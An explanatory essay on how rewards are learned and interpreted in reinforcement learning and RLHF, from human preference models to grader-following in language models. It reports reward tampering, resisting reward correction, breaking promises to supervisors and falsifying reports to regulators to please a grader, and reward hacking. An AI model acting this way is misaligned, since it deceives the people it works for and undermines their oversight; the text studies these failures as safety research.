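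Regret and bootstrapped return agree here, but they can disagree when the starting states differ. Suppose one driver starts in a bad position, worth −5, and makes no mistakes. Another starts in a position worth 10 and makes mistakes that reduce its value to 8. Neither earns any reward along the way. The first driver has lower regret, but the second has a higher bootstrapped return. Which driver people prefer therefore depends on whether they judge the driving or the result.

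Luck has a similar effect. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 0.1% chance of paying 100. Buying it has a regret of 0.9, even in a segment where it wins. That segment has a partial return of 99, so a person who judges by outcomes would prefer it to one in which nobody buys a ticket. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by outcomes or by regret, depending on their training and on how the question is asked.

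Judgements of decisions contain information that judgements of outcomes lack. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. Someone who compares partial returns without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, even though the risky action is better on average only at 11. Someone who compares regret prefers the risky action at 11, even in a segment where it loses, and the safe action at 9. This person has already weighed the possible outcomes by their probabilities, whereas an observer using the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would have to work out that weighing from choices between lotteries.

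### How people compared segments in an experiment

Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them a game in which a delivery van moves around a 10 × 10 grid. Each move gives a reward of −1 on an ordinary road and −2 on brick. Coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. An episode ends with +50 if the van reaches the destination or −50 if it hits a sheep. The instructions gave all the rewards in dollars, and participants played the game before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of segments each. The researchers removed participants who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

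Since the researchers knew the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and the regret of every segment and see which predicted the answers better. They measured this by the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual answer, so a lower number is better:

| Model | Average loss | Equivalent probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
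| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret beats chance by almost twice as much as partial return does, but neither predicts individual answers well. A second test gives stronger evidence against partial return. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment in which the van's position improved more or worsened less. If they had considered only partial return, the change in position would not have affected their choices.

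The researchers then hid the true rewards and inferred them from the answers. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. In this game, then, the less accurate partial return model mainly needed more data. But the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help that model, and without them it did worse than choosing moves at random.

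The van's moves involved no chance, so the experiment cannot show whether people judge decisions or expected results. The experiment also tested regret with participants who knew the rewards and could practise. In a harder task, people may not know what the best decision would have been.

### Changing what people compare

A designer could also try to make people fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways to do this in the delivery game. First, they showed 39 people each segment's partial return and 43 others its regret, while a control group of 42 saw only the segments. Nobody told the participants to use these numbers, but their answers moved towards whichever quantity they saw. This would not work in practice, because a designer who could display the numbers would already know the rewards.

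Second, they taught groups of ten people to calculate one of the two quantities before answering, which also worked for both. When other participants had to apply the training to a new game with different rewards, only those trained in partial return changed their answers significantly. The researchers suspect that calculating regret was too tiring. Third, they changed only the wording of the question, which had a significant effect for only some quantities and settings.

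All participants learned the rewards of the game they judged, so the interventions changed how they turned those rewards into answers, not the rewards themselves. The same goal can therefore produce different comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that such answers are more like survey responses than observations of fixed preferences. A number inferred from the answers measures the reward for a step only if the designer has correctly identified the question people were answering.

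### When a learned advantage serves as the reward

Suppose people choose by regret but the program assumes they choose by partial return. The program fits one number to each step so that the sums explain people's choices. The advantages meet this condition, so the program learns them, and the designer mistakes them for rewards. In the grid where every step has a reward of −1, the learned "reward" is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away from it.

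Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that this mistake would be harmless if the program learned the advantages exactly. Using advantages as rewards amounts to potential-based shaping with the best policy's values as the potential, so the same actions remain best. In their simulations, the agent also learned faster from the advantages than from the true rewards. The researchers suggest that this is why methods based on partial return have worked so well despite describing people poorly.

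In practice, the learned numbers contain errors. If the same constant is added to every step, the error can't usually be detected from the comparisons, because the two segments in a pair usually have the same length and both sums change equally. (Skalse and colleagues' result avoids this problem because it allows segments of different lengths.) Suppose the program adds 1.5 to every advantage in the grid. A step towards the goal is then worth 1.5 and a step away from it −0.5. Going back and forth earns 1 per round trip, so an agent without a discount will never finish. Subtracting a constant could make an agent quit a task that it should continue forever.

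Knox and colleagues predicted that the loop with the highest sum would determine which of these problems occurs. They compared an agent that maximises the sum of the learned numbers with one that takes the action with the highest number in each state. In 1,080 runs on small grids, the two agents performed differently in only 75, and the prediction was right in 73 of these. Taking the action with the highest number avoids the problem, because adding a constant to every number does not change which action that is. Another remedy is to add to the data steps with a reward of 0 after the end of an episode. This brought the highest number in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

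### Separating goals from beliefs

Regret has a further weakness, which more data cannot fix. Marklund and Van Roy imagine a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. One segment goes left and has a reward of −1. Another heads more directly for the treasure and has a reward of −2. A person may prefer the left segment because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. A program that knows the real grid and assumes the person compares segments by regret can fit this preference only by wrongly inferring a large reward on the left.

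The bootstrapped return allows a better explanation, that the person expects a lot of reward after reaching the left edge but gets none for being there. Comparisons can distinguish this expectation, V, from reward because V counts only once, at the end of a segment, while a reward counts every time its step occurs. If two segments end in the same state, V cancels out and the choice between them depends only on rewards.

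Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which this separation succeeds. It assumes that some reward function represents the person's preferences between lotteries over endless histories, and that the person imagines a particular future, with some policy and transition probabilities. They prefer one segment to another exactly when they prefer the endless lottery that starts with it and continues as imagined. The long-run share of time spent in each state of the imagined future must be the same wherever that future begins.

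Under these assumptions, the theorem has two parts:

1. There are functions r and V for which the bootstrapped return matches all the person's preferences between segments.
2. For any such pair, r alone represents the person's preferences between endless lotteries.

Such a pair exists because we can subtract c, the average reward per step in the imagined future, from every reward. The rewards after a segment then have a finite total, V, which depends only on the state where the segment ends. The person's beliefs affect the new rewards only through c, which is the same for every step, so subtracting c does not change the ranking of endless histories.

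The beliefs can be wrong, but they must meet the condition on long-run shares. This excludes anyone who thinks one segment leads to permanent ruin and another to lasting success, and such beliefs are common when the stakes are high.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated people who had the same goal. One of them believed that the grid wraps around. The program inferred nearly the same rewards from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons of short segments to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both segments in each pair ended in the same state. The simulated people followed the model exactly, which real people would not do.

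A program that assumes bootstrapped return also works if people actually use partial return, which is the special case where V is 0 everywhere. Marklund and Van Roy compare what happens for each combination, given unlimited data and a program that knows how the environment works:

| What people compare | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes cumulative advantage | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
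|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Works | Can fail | Works |
| Cumulative advantage | Works if beliefs are correct | Works if beliefs are correct | Works if beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | Can fail | Can fail | Works |

Recent methods deal with the problem in different ways. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) assumes that people add up a segment's rewards and then estimate how the policy they are watching will continue, which is easier than working out what the best policy would do. Its algorithm uses the comparisons to improve the policy directly, without learning a reward function. It beat three other algorithms in most tests on simulated robots and a language model, and its lead grew as tasks became longer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses complete trajectories instead of segments. If both trajectories begin and end in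 the same states and chance plays no part, all three models predict the same choice. But a judgement about a long trajectory gives little indication of which step was responsible.

### When means become ends

If people choose by bootstrapped return but the program assumes they choose by partial return, the learned reward for a state can include the value of what the person expects to come after it. The agent may then pursue a means for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a small example to show how much harm this can do.

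The agent moves between three states: waiting, preparation and the goal. Their rewards are 0, −1 and a large number, say 100. Each attempt to leave the waiting state has a 1% chance of success, so leaving takes 100 steps on average. The agent can then stay in preparation or move on to the goal, and it always returns from the goal to waiting. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do. The worst it can do is stay in preparation forever, which earns −1 per step.

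Preparation has a low reward but a high value, because the goal comes next. If we set the value of waiting to 0, preparation has a value of about 97 and the goal about 99. Now suppose the learned reward is 97% true reward and 3% value:

| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

Under the learned rewards, a full round earns about 1 per step, while staying in preparation earns 1.9. The agent therefore stays in preparation forever, the worst possible behaviour, even though the learned reward for the goal is almost exactly right. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value in the mixture, however small, has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

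They also prove that the usual method can produce such rewards. Suppose people compare two single steps from the same state, and the program gives each state one reward. The reward for the shared state cancels out, so people choose according to the values of the next states. The program fits these choices using rewards alone, so each state's learned reward is its value plus a constant.

This is consistent with Knox and colleagues' finding that a learned advantage is often harmless, because an advantage measures the change in value from one state to the next. Staying in preparation leaves the value unchanged and carries a penalty of 1, so its advantage is negative. But if the agent receives the value itself as a reward, it collects about 97 for every step it stays. Comparisons of steps from the same state cannot distinguish between these two reward functions, because they differ only by the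 value of the shared starting state. Which one the program learns depends on the form of reward function the designer allows. A reward for states alone cannot represent an advantage, which also depends on the action.

Marklund and colleagues find a similar pattern in a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If the learned reward is high whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, the therapist may keep arranging for this to happen and never cure the patient, since a cured patient would stop coming.

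The three-state example is a worst case. If leaving the waiting state took two steps on average and the goal were worth 10, a 3% share of value would do no harm. Marklund and colleagues expect problems where a high reward is hard to obtain repeatedly and the agent can easily remain in a state with high value but low reward. They leave open how many real tasks are like this.

### One score for a whole response

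Most language models that learn from human comparisons receive a much coarser reward. People compare two complete responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each response a single number. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calls this the standard mechanism. According to *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025), most classical RLHF methods treat the entire response as one action.

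A segment then consists of a single step, so its partial return is one reward and the discount factor has no effect. Knox and colleagues note that the score can equally well be interpreted as an advantage, and that the training would be the same. The interpretation matters in a conversation with several turns. Someone who prefers a reply that asks a clarifying question probably does so because of the answer it will lead to. If the score is a reward, designers who train the model to maximise it for each reply separately are in effect setting γ to 0 and ignoring the rest of the conversation. If the score is an advantage, it already takes the rest of the conversation into account, so maximising it for each reply is correct.

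A score also has to represent many people at once. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* gives an example with three responses, A, B and C. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This can happen even if each person has a consistent ranking. In the logistic model, A's score would have to be 0.69 higher than B's, B's 0.69 higher than C's, and C's 0.69 higher than A's, which is impossible. A reward model that cannot distinguish some of the responses may hide such a cycle, but only by ignoring real differences between them. Lambert writes in *The Nature of Preferences* that even one person's preferences may shift while they label many examples in a row, whereas a reward function is supposed to be fixed.

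A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its designers still need a reward for each token. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes a common solution, in which the state is the prompt and all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Every token has a reward of 0 except the last, which receives the whole score, much as a chess game is scored only when it ends. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) does the same for reasoning problems, where the score is exact because a program checks the answer and gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.

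### Scores for steps and tokens

Designers can also score each step of a model's reasoning. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward is the sum of scores for the steps leading to it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Hunter Lightman and colleagues, as evidence that feedback on steps can improve mathematical reasoning. But step scores are harder to collect, and *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still uses only outcome rewards.

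*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that badly specified process rewards are easier to exploit than outcome rewards, whereas *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates process rewards as harder to exploit. An outcome reward cannot distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky shortcut to the right answer. A process reward can lead a model to take steps for their own sake. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 and every valid step earns 0.1, a correct solution in four steps earns 1.4, while twenty valid but pointless steps that lead to a wrong answer earn 2. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* notes that feedback on steps can produce needlessly long reasoning.

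*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents scores for steps as an application of potential-based shaping. But adding up scores for valid steps, as in the example, is not potential-based shaping and can change which policy is best.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) yields a number for each token without anyone judging steps. It trains a language model on comparisons of whole responses and needs no separate reward model. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the reward that is implicit in the trained model. For a response y to a prompt x, it is

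r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the trained model's probability of the response, π₀ is the original model's and β is a positive constant. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so

r(x, y) = Σ β log [π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)].

Suppose a response has two tokens, and training raises the probability of the first from 0.5 to 0.6 and that of the second from 0.2 to 0.4. With β = 1, the tokens' rewards are log 1.2 ≈ 0.18 and log 2 ≈ 0.69. Their sum is log 2.4 ≈ 0.88, which is the logarithm of the factor by which the whole response's probability rises, from 0.1 to 0.24.

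Each of these rewards depends on a single step only because the state contains the prompt and all earlier tokens. Many other splits, such as giving the first token 0 and the second 0.88, would explain every comparison of whole responses just as well. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* makes the related point that the token-level version of DPO is sound in theory but hard to train, because people's answers apply only to whole responses.

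Other methods choose a split by a rule. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) gives each sentence a share of the response's score and then divides that share among the sentence's tokens. If a response scores 2 and its three sentences have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the sentences receive 1, 0.6 and 0.4. The shares cannot be negative, so a false sentence in a good response still receives some credit. *Se-DPO* (2026) instead learns how much credit each token should get, and these amounts change during training. In one test, only about a third of the tokens in the top fifth for credit early in training were still there at the end.

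## Reward as a received signal, as a judgement of the world and as a training input

A designer can attach a number to every token, chess move or repair without deciding what the number is for. Researchers understand rewards in at least three ways:

- as a signal that the agent receives and tries to increase;
- as a judgement of how good the world is, whether or not the agent can perceive it;
- as an input to training, which changes how the agent behaves without stating what it should want.

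The choice between these three views of reward matters when an agent can interfere with the signal, or when its goal concerns something that will happen after it is shut down. The choice makes little difference for a robot in a maze, because the same behaviour makes sense on all three views.

### A signal that the agent tries to increase

In Sutton and Barto's framework, rewards reach the agent from its environment, just as states do. Taken literally, this means the agent's goal is to receive high numbers, however it gets them. Tom Everitt and colleagues study reward tampering, in which an agent raises its reward by interfering with the process that produces it.

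Suppose a robot runs the workshop, and a meter on the wall sends it the rewards. The robot can spend one step, earning nothing, rewiring the meter to show 10 forever. At γ = 0.9, this has a return of 0.9 × 10/(1 − 0.9) = 90, while the best way of running the workshop has a return of only about 22.4. Until the robot discovers the wiring, the meter's rewards match the owner's goal exactly, so its good behaviour does not show which one it is pursuing.

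One remedy from Everitt and colleagues is to make the robot judge every plan by its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function. Rewiring is then worth 0 if the robot expects to stand idle afterwards, and 0.9 × 22.4 ≈ 20.1 if it expects to carry on working, because rewiring wastes a step. In both cases the robot should leave the meter alone. But if the robot's planning accounts for how a new reward function would change its behaviour, it also has a reason to stop the owner from correcting the old one. Making the robot ignore such changes when it plans removes this reason.

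The robot can also leave the reward function alone and falsify its inputs. If the function counts finished goods in a camera image, the robot could hold a photograph of a full shelf in front of the camera. The current reward function would still give this image a high reward, so the first remedy does not help. The designer could instead apply the function to the robot's best estimate of what is on the shelf, which the photograph would not change. The reward is then a judgement of the world rather than a signal that the robot receives.

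A received signal is also a poor guide to what happens after the agent shuts down. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy describes a bodyguard robot that can stop an assassin's bullets only by blocking them with its body. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step its client is alive, it receives nothing more after blocking the bullets, even if the client lives another fifty years. The designer could add a large reward for blocking bullets, but the robot would then also sacrifice itself when the client was safe behind a wall. To choose the right reward, the designer has to estimate how the client's life will go after the robot stops receiving rewards.

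### Judging worlds that the agent does not see

Kosoy also imagines Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to save someone in Africa from malaria. She cares about the result but will probably never see it. In *Utility versus Reward function*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) asks whether such a goal differs in kind from a reward. He defines a reward function on the agent's history, which is its actions and observations so far. A utility function assigns a number to each possible world. Two worlds can contain the same history. For example, Alice may observe the same things whether or not her donation saves anyone.

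If the agent knows how many steps it will take, every reward function has an equivalent utility function and vice versa. Armstrong proves this by constructing each from the other:

1. Given a reward function, the utility of a world is the sum of the rewards along the agent's history in that world.
2. Given a utility function, we choose any policy as a default. After each step, we calculate the expected utility if the agent follows the default from then on. The reward for the step is the change in this forecast.

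The rewards in the second construction add up to the expected utility given the complete history, minus the forecast at the start, because the intermediate forecasts cancel, as potentials do in shaping. The agent cannot change the starting forecast, so it ranks its policies the same way with either function.

For example, suppose an agent has two steps before its shutdown, in which it can plant a tree and then water it. The tree has a 30% chance of surviving if the agent only plants it and an 80% chance if the agent also waters it. A surviving tree has a utility of 10, although the agent will never see it. Two choices of default give different rewards for the two steps:

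| What the agent does | Expected utility | Rewards if the default is to do nothing | Rewards if the default is to plant and water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and waters | 8 | 3, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Only plants | 3 | 3, 0 | 0, −5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0, 0 | −8, 0 |

The totals in the last two columns differ by 8 in every row, so both sets of rewards lead to the same choices. Bowling and colleagues' history-dependent rewards also measure changes in utility, but someone has to say how good it would be to stop after each step. Armstrong's forecasts avoid this but depend on an arbitrary default. For example, planting is worth 3 with one default and 0 with the other.

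The construction lets an agent care about what happens after its shutdown, since the last reward already includes a forecast of it. A reader of Armstrong's post worried that such an agent might deceive itself. For example, it might consider it wrong to kill everyone and replace them with happier people, but prefer a world with the happier people, and so do it anyway and erase the memory. Someone pointed out in reply that this would tempt only an agent that wants to believe utility is high, and that an agent that wants utility to be high gains nothing from forgetting, because its utility function can depend on the actual history of the world.

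### Utilities without matching rewards

For agents that may run forever, the equivalence holds in only one direction. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the discounted return is a bounded utility function.

In the other direction, Armstrong's construction works if the effect on utility of the agent's actions after step n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Even then, the rewards may be unbounded, because the construction divides each change in the forecast by its discount. Suppose watering a garden on day n adds 1/n² to utility. The total never exceeds 1.65, yet at γ = 0.9 the reward for watering must be about 3.4 on day 100 and about 32,000 on day 200.

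Armstrong also gives an example where the construction fails. An agent has two actions, a and b, and its utility is 1 if it takes a forever and 0 if it ever takes b. If the default is to take b forever, the forecast is always 0, so every reward is 0 and the agent has no incentive to choose a.

However, this failure comes from the choice of default. If the default is to take a forever, the forecast stays at 1 until the agent first takes b, and then falls to 0. The reward for that step is −1 divided by its discount. Every history that contains b then has a return of −1, and the history without b has a return of 0, so the ranking is correct. These rewards have no lower limit, but they do represent the utility function.

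A small change to the example leaves no matching rewards. Let the utility be 1 if the agent takes b infinitely often and 0 otherwise, and suppose some rewards had returns equal to these utilities. The agent could take b until its running total rose above 0.9, which must happen eventually because taking b forever has a return of 1. It could then take a until the total fell below 0.1, which must also happen because taking a forever from then on has a return of 0. If the agent kept alternating, it would take b infinitely often, so its return should be 1, but its running total would never converge. Rescaling the utilities does not help, and neither does letting the rewards depend on the entire history. Armstrong's conclusion that some bounded utility functions have no equivalent reward function is therefore correct, though his example does not establish it.

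These results assume the agent can calculate expected values exactly. Armstrong suggests that in practice a utility function is more useful when designers know which final outcomes they want, and a reward function is more useful when they know which local moves are best.

### Learning about rewards that the agent cannot perceive

When an agent cannot perceive a reward, its designer can replace the reward with its expected value given the agent's observations. Kosoy shows that this changes each policy's regret but not its expected utility. Regret here means the utility the agent is expected to lose compared with an agent that knew the true environment from the start. Knox and colleagues' model uses a different meaning of regret.

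Take Kosoy's example of a robot that sorts balls into bins by weight. Each ball is solid gold or solid silver, and the robot can see which, but it does not know which metal is heavier. Suppose it has ten steps and considers both answers equally likely. Each correctly sorted ball has a reward of 1, and the robot can use one step to weigh the metals instead of sorting a ball. An informed robot would earn 10:

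| Plan | Expected utility | Regret with the true rewards | Regret with expected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh first, then sort nine balls | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Guess and sort ten balls | 5 | 5 | 4 |

With expected rewards, every ball that the robot sorts before weighing counts as 0.5, whichever bin it goes into. Even a robot that already knew the answer would have to weigh the metals before its rewards rose to 1, so the most it could get is 9. Weighing first is the better plan in both versions, but with expected rewards, regret no longer includes the reward lost in finding out which outcomes are good.

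In some environments, no experiment could reveal the reward. Kosoy describes an agent with two actions that lead to states with different rewards but no observable difference, so the agent cannot learn which action is better. To avoid such cases, Kosoy concentrates on rewards that depend only on how the environment would respond to the agent's actions. For any such reward, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate.

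Under this restriction, if all of the robot bodyguard's observations after its destruction are the same, its death must have the same reward whether or not the client survives. Kosoy considers letting the robot expect to watch the world as a ghost, unable to act, but calls this a fragile solution. Another solution is to allow many dead states that look alike but have different rewards. The robot can then have a good reason to sacrifice itself, but there is no guarantee that it could learn when to do so. Kosoy thinks an outside adviser could supply the missing knowledge.

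### Whether value has to be added up over time

AI safety researchers Abram Demski and Richard Ngo have debated whether goals are easier to understand as rewards or as utilities. Ngo preferred rewards because they are designed for sequences of decisions. Demski objected that people usually assume an agent can observe its rewards, and that some reasonable preferences do not fit that assumption. One example is utilitarianism, which judges a world by the well-being of everyone in it.

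Demski suggested a broader format in which utility is a weighted sum of local values, each of which is a judgement of one part of the world's history. When the values are rewards, each part is a single time step. For a utilitarian, each part is one person's life, and the judgement is of how well it goes. Ngo replied that if rewards need not be observable, the reward for each time step could be everyone's net happiness at that step.

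Ngo's reply works if the value of a life is the sum of its moments, because adding them up by person or by time step then gives the same total. It can fail if the value of a life depends on how its moments relate to each other. Suppose two people's happiness over three steps is 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 in one world, while both have 2, 2, 2 in another. Net happiness is 4 at every step in both worlds. A utilitarian who judges a life by its worst moment gives the first world 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 2 + 2 = 4. A reward on single steps could express this difference only if the state recorded how each person's life had gone so far.

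Demski's second objection came from physics. In relativity, observers who move relative to each other can disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, so there is no unique way to divide the history of the universe into steps. Ngo thought this had little to do with how agents represent their goals, since people reason well enough without relativity. Demski replied that a general theory of rational agents should not depend on a needless assumption about time.

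With a discount factor below 1, an event's weight depends on the step to which we assign it, so the total depends on how we divide time into steps. A plain total of happiness avoids this because it counts every moment once. The dependence on steps limits discounted rewards as a general account of value, but it hardly matters for a robot or a workshop.

### A better reward than the designer's own measure

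So far, the reward has expressed what the designer wants. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto argued in 2009 that designers should separate the agent's reward from their own goals. They used one function to score an agent's whole history and another to reward it, then searched for the reward function that led to the best scores.

In one simulation, food and water were in different corners of a grid, and the agent could eat only when it was not thirsty. Its score was the number of steps on which it was not hungry, so thirst affected the score only indirectly. Within a limited lifetime, agents scored better with a reward function that depended on both hunger and thirst than with the obvious one, which depended only on hunger.

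The extra reward helped because the agent had to discover that a trip to the water would later allow it to eat. With unlimited experience, it could have learned this from the score alone. The best reward function therefore depends on the agent's learning algorithm and lifetime as well as the designer's preferences. An observer who treated the rewards in this experiment as the designer's judgements would wrongly conclude that the designer cared about thirst for its own sake.

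### Turner's case for reward as a cause of learning

Alex Turner (2022) goes further in *Reward is not the optimization target*. In many algorithms, the neural network that chooses the actions never receives the reward as an input. A separate part of the training program uses it to adjust the network. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest such algorithms, actions become more likely in similar situations if high returns followed them. Turner compares this to chiselling grooves into the agent and makes two claims:

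- Agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, will not mainly value reward itself.
- A reward is not a kind of utility, because its role is to change the agent, not to state how good an outcome is.

The first claim depends on Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. To count as one, an agent must get a lot of reward and also reliably prefer reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. During training, the robot responds to rubbish and bins, so pressing the button strengthens those responses. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no trained habit of pursuing button presses. It may even avoid pressing the button, because doing so could change it into a robot that no longer clears up rubbish.

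One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent receives reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but most people do not make that their main aim.

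Another objection is that some algorithms provably converge to a policy with the highest possible return. If pressing the button has the highest return, an agent trained with such an algorithm must eventually learn to press it. Turner answers that these theorems require the agent to explore thoroughly. An agent that had to try everything would soon destroy itself, so real agents do not meet the conditions.

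In the comments, Paul Christiano argues that a capable agent with a good understanding of the world will usually earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should favour the first approach over time, unless the reward matches the task perfectly. Lukas Finnveden gives the example of an AI that learns from human ratings. If the ratings differ even slightly from what people really want, the AI can nearly always earn slightly more reward by thinking about the ratings.

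Steve Byrnes takes a position between the two. Early in training, reward and task completion may be so closely correlated that an agent comes to want either or both. An agent that wants to complete the task may then avoid situations that would teach it to want reward instead. Byrnes would therefore claim only that agents will not *necessarily* try to maximise reward. Ngo also considers Turner's version too strong, though he agrees that incomplete exploration can leave an agent with goals other than reward.

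This weaker claim is better supported. Turner later limited the post's claims to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment. Turner also said that starting from a pretrained language model could change the conclusions in ways the post had not analysed. This matters because a language model may have learned about graders and rewards from text before its reinforcement learning begins.

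The second claim has stronger support. Potential-based shaping can give even a winning move in chess a negative reward, and Singh and colleagues' thirst-based rewards show that a useful reward need not match what the designer values. But a designer can still derive rewards from preferences, as the representation theorems allow, and those rewards do carry information about how good outcomes are, even though the training program uses them only to adjust the agent. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote an earlier paper on how trained systems can acquire goals of their own, thinks part of the dispute is about terminology. He agrees that a reward need not be the agent's goal, but sees no harm in calling it the training program's objective.

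On Turner's view, the bodyguard presents no special difficulty for training, because the destroyed robot does not have to receive anything. A simulation can continue after the robot's destruction, and the training program can use the client's later survival to make blocking the bullets more likely in future runs. This does not settle whether later versions of the robot will care about the client or only about what their trainers want to see.

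### Models that follow their grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, investigated this question in language models. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave the same way, so the researchers had to find a way to distinguish them.

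Researchers trained two copies of a model on different versions of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one version, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and the company's leadership prefers double ones. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, so the model cannot simply imitate other AI systems. If the model's choice of quotation marks changes with the grader's supposed preference, the model is following the grader.

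The researchers first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please, but the one trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training and note that the original model already leaned towards the grader.

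They then studied four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. This increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The models' behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

One experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

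| Version of o3 | Grader rewards task completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's choices depended far more on the grader. In the second column, it usually gave up the task when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which is especially relevant to Turner's definition. A general increase in honesty cannot explain the difference between the columns, though it may explain part of the low figure. Both pairs of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, so the researchers suspect that both pairs made promises more prominent. The pattern also appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

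Training that rewards cheating increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred style. The shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

These results count against the prediction that trained agents will pay little attention to reward, at least for language models in tests like these. They do not show that such models value reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking includes pleasing a grader for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to the model. The models also received no reward during the tests. They acted on beliefs about what a grader would approve of, which is different from wanting a high reward signal.

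The tendency can also depend on the situation. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude in the worst training environments it could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks, but was no worse than the ordinary version when a request involved no grading or hacking. For example, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. Anthropic could make it misbehave on such requests by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. A single measure of a model's reward-seeking would miss this difference.

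### Which traits training makes more common

Training can make a trait more common even when the reward doesn't depend on it, as with Turner's red object. Suppose a language model gives ten equally likely answers to a question, of which five are correct. Four of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones contain a table. The reward depends only on correctness. If training makes each correct answer twice as likely as each wrong one, the share of correct answers rises from 50% to about 67%, and the share with a table rises from 50% to 60%.

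*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. In a simple simulation, a trait that was not in the reward function became more common when it accompanied high-quality actions and less common when it accompanied poor ones. If no action has the trait to begin with, training cannot select for it.

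*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar idea to predict how the behaviour of a language model will change.

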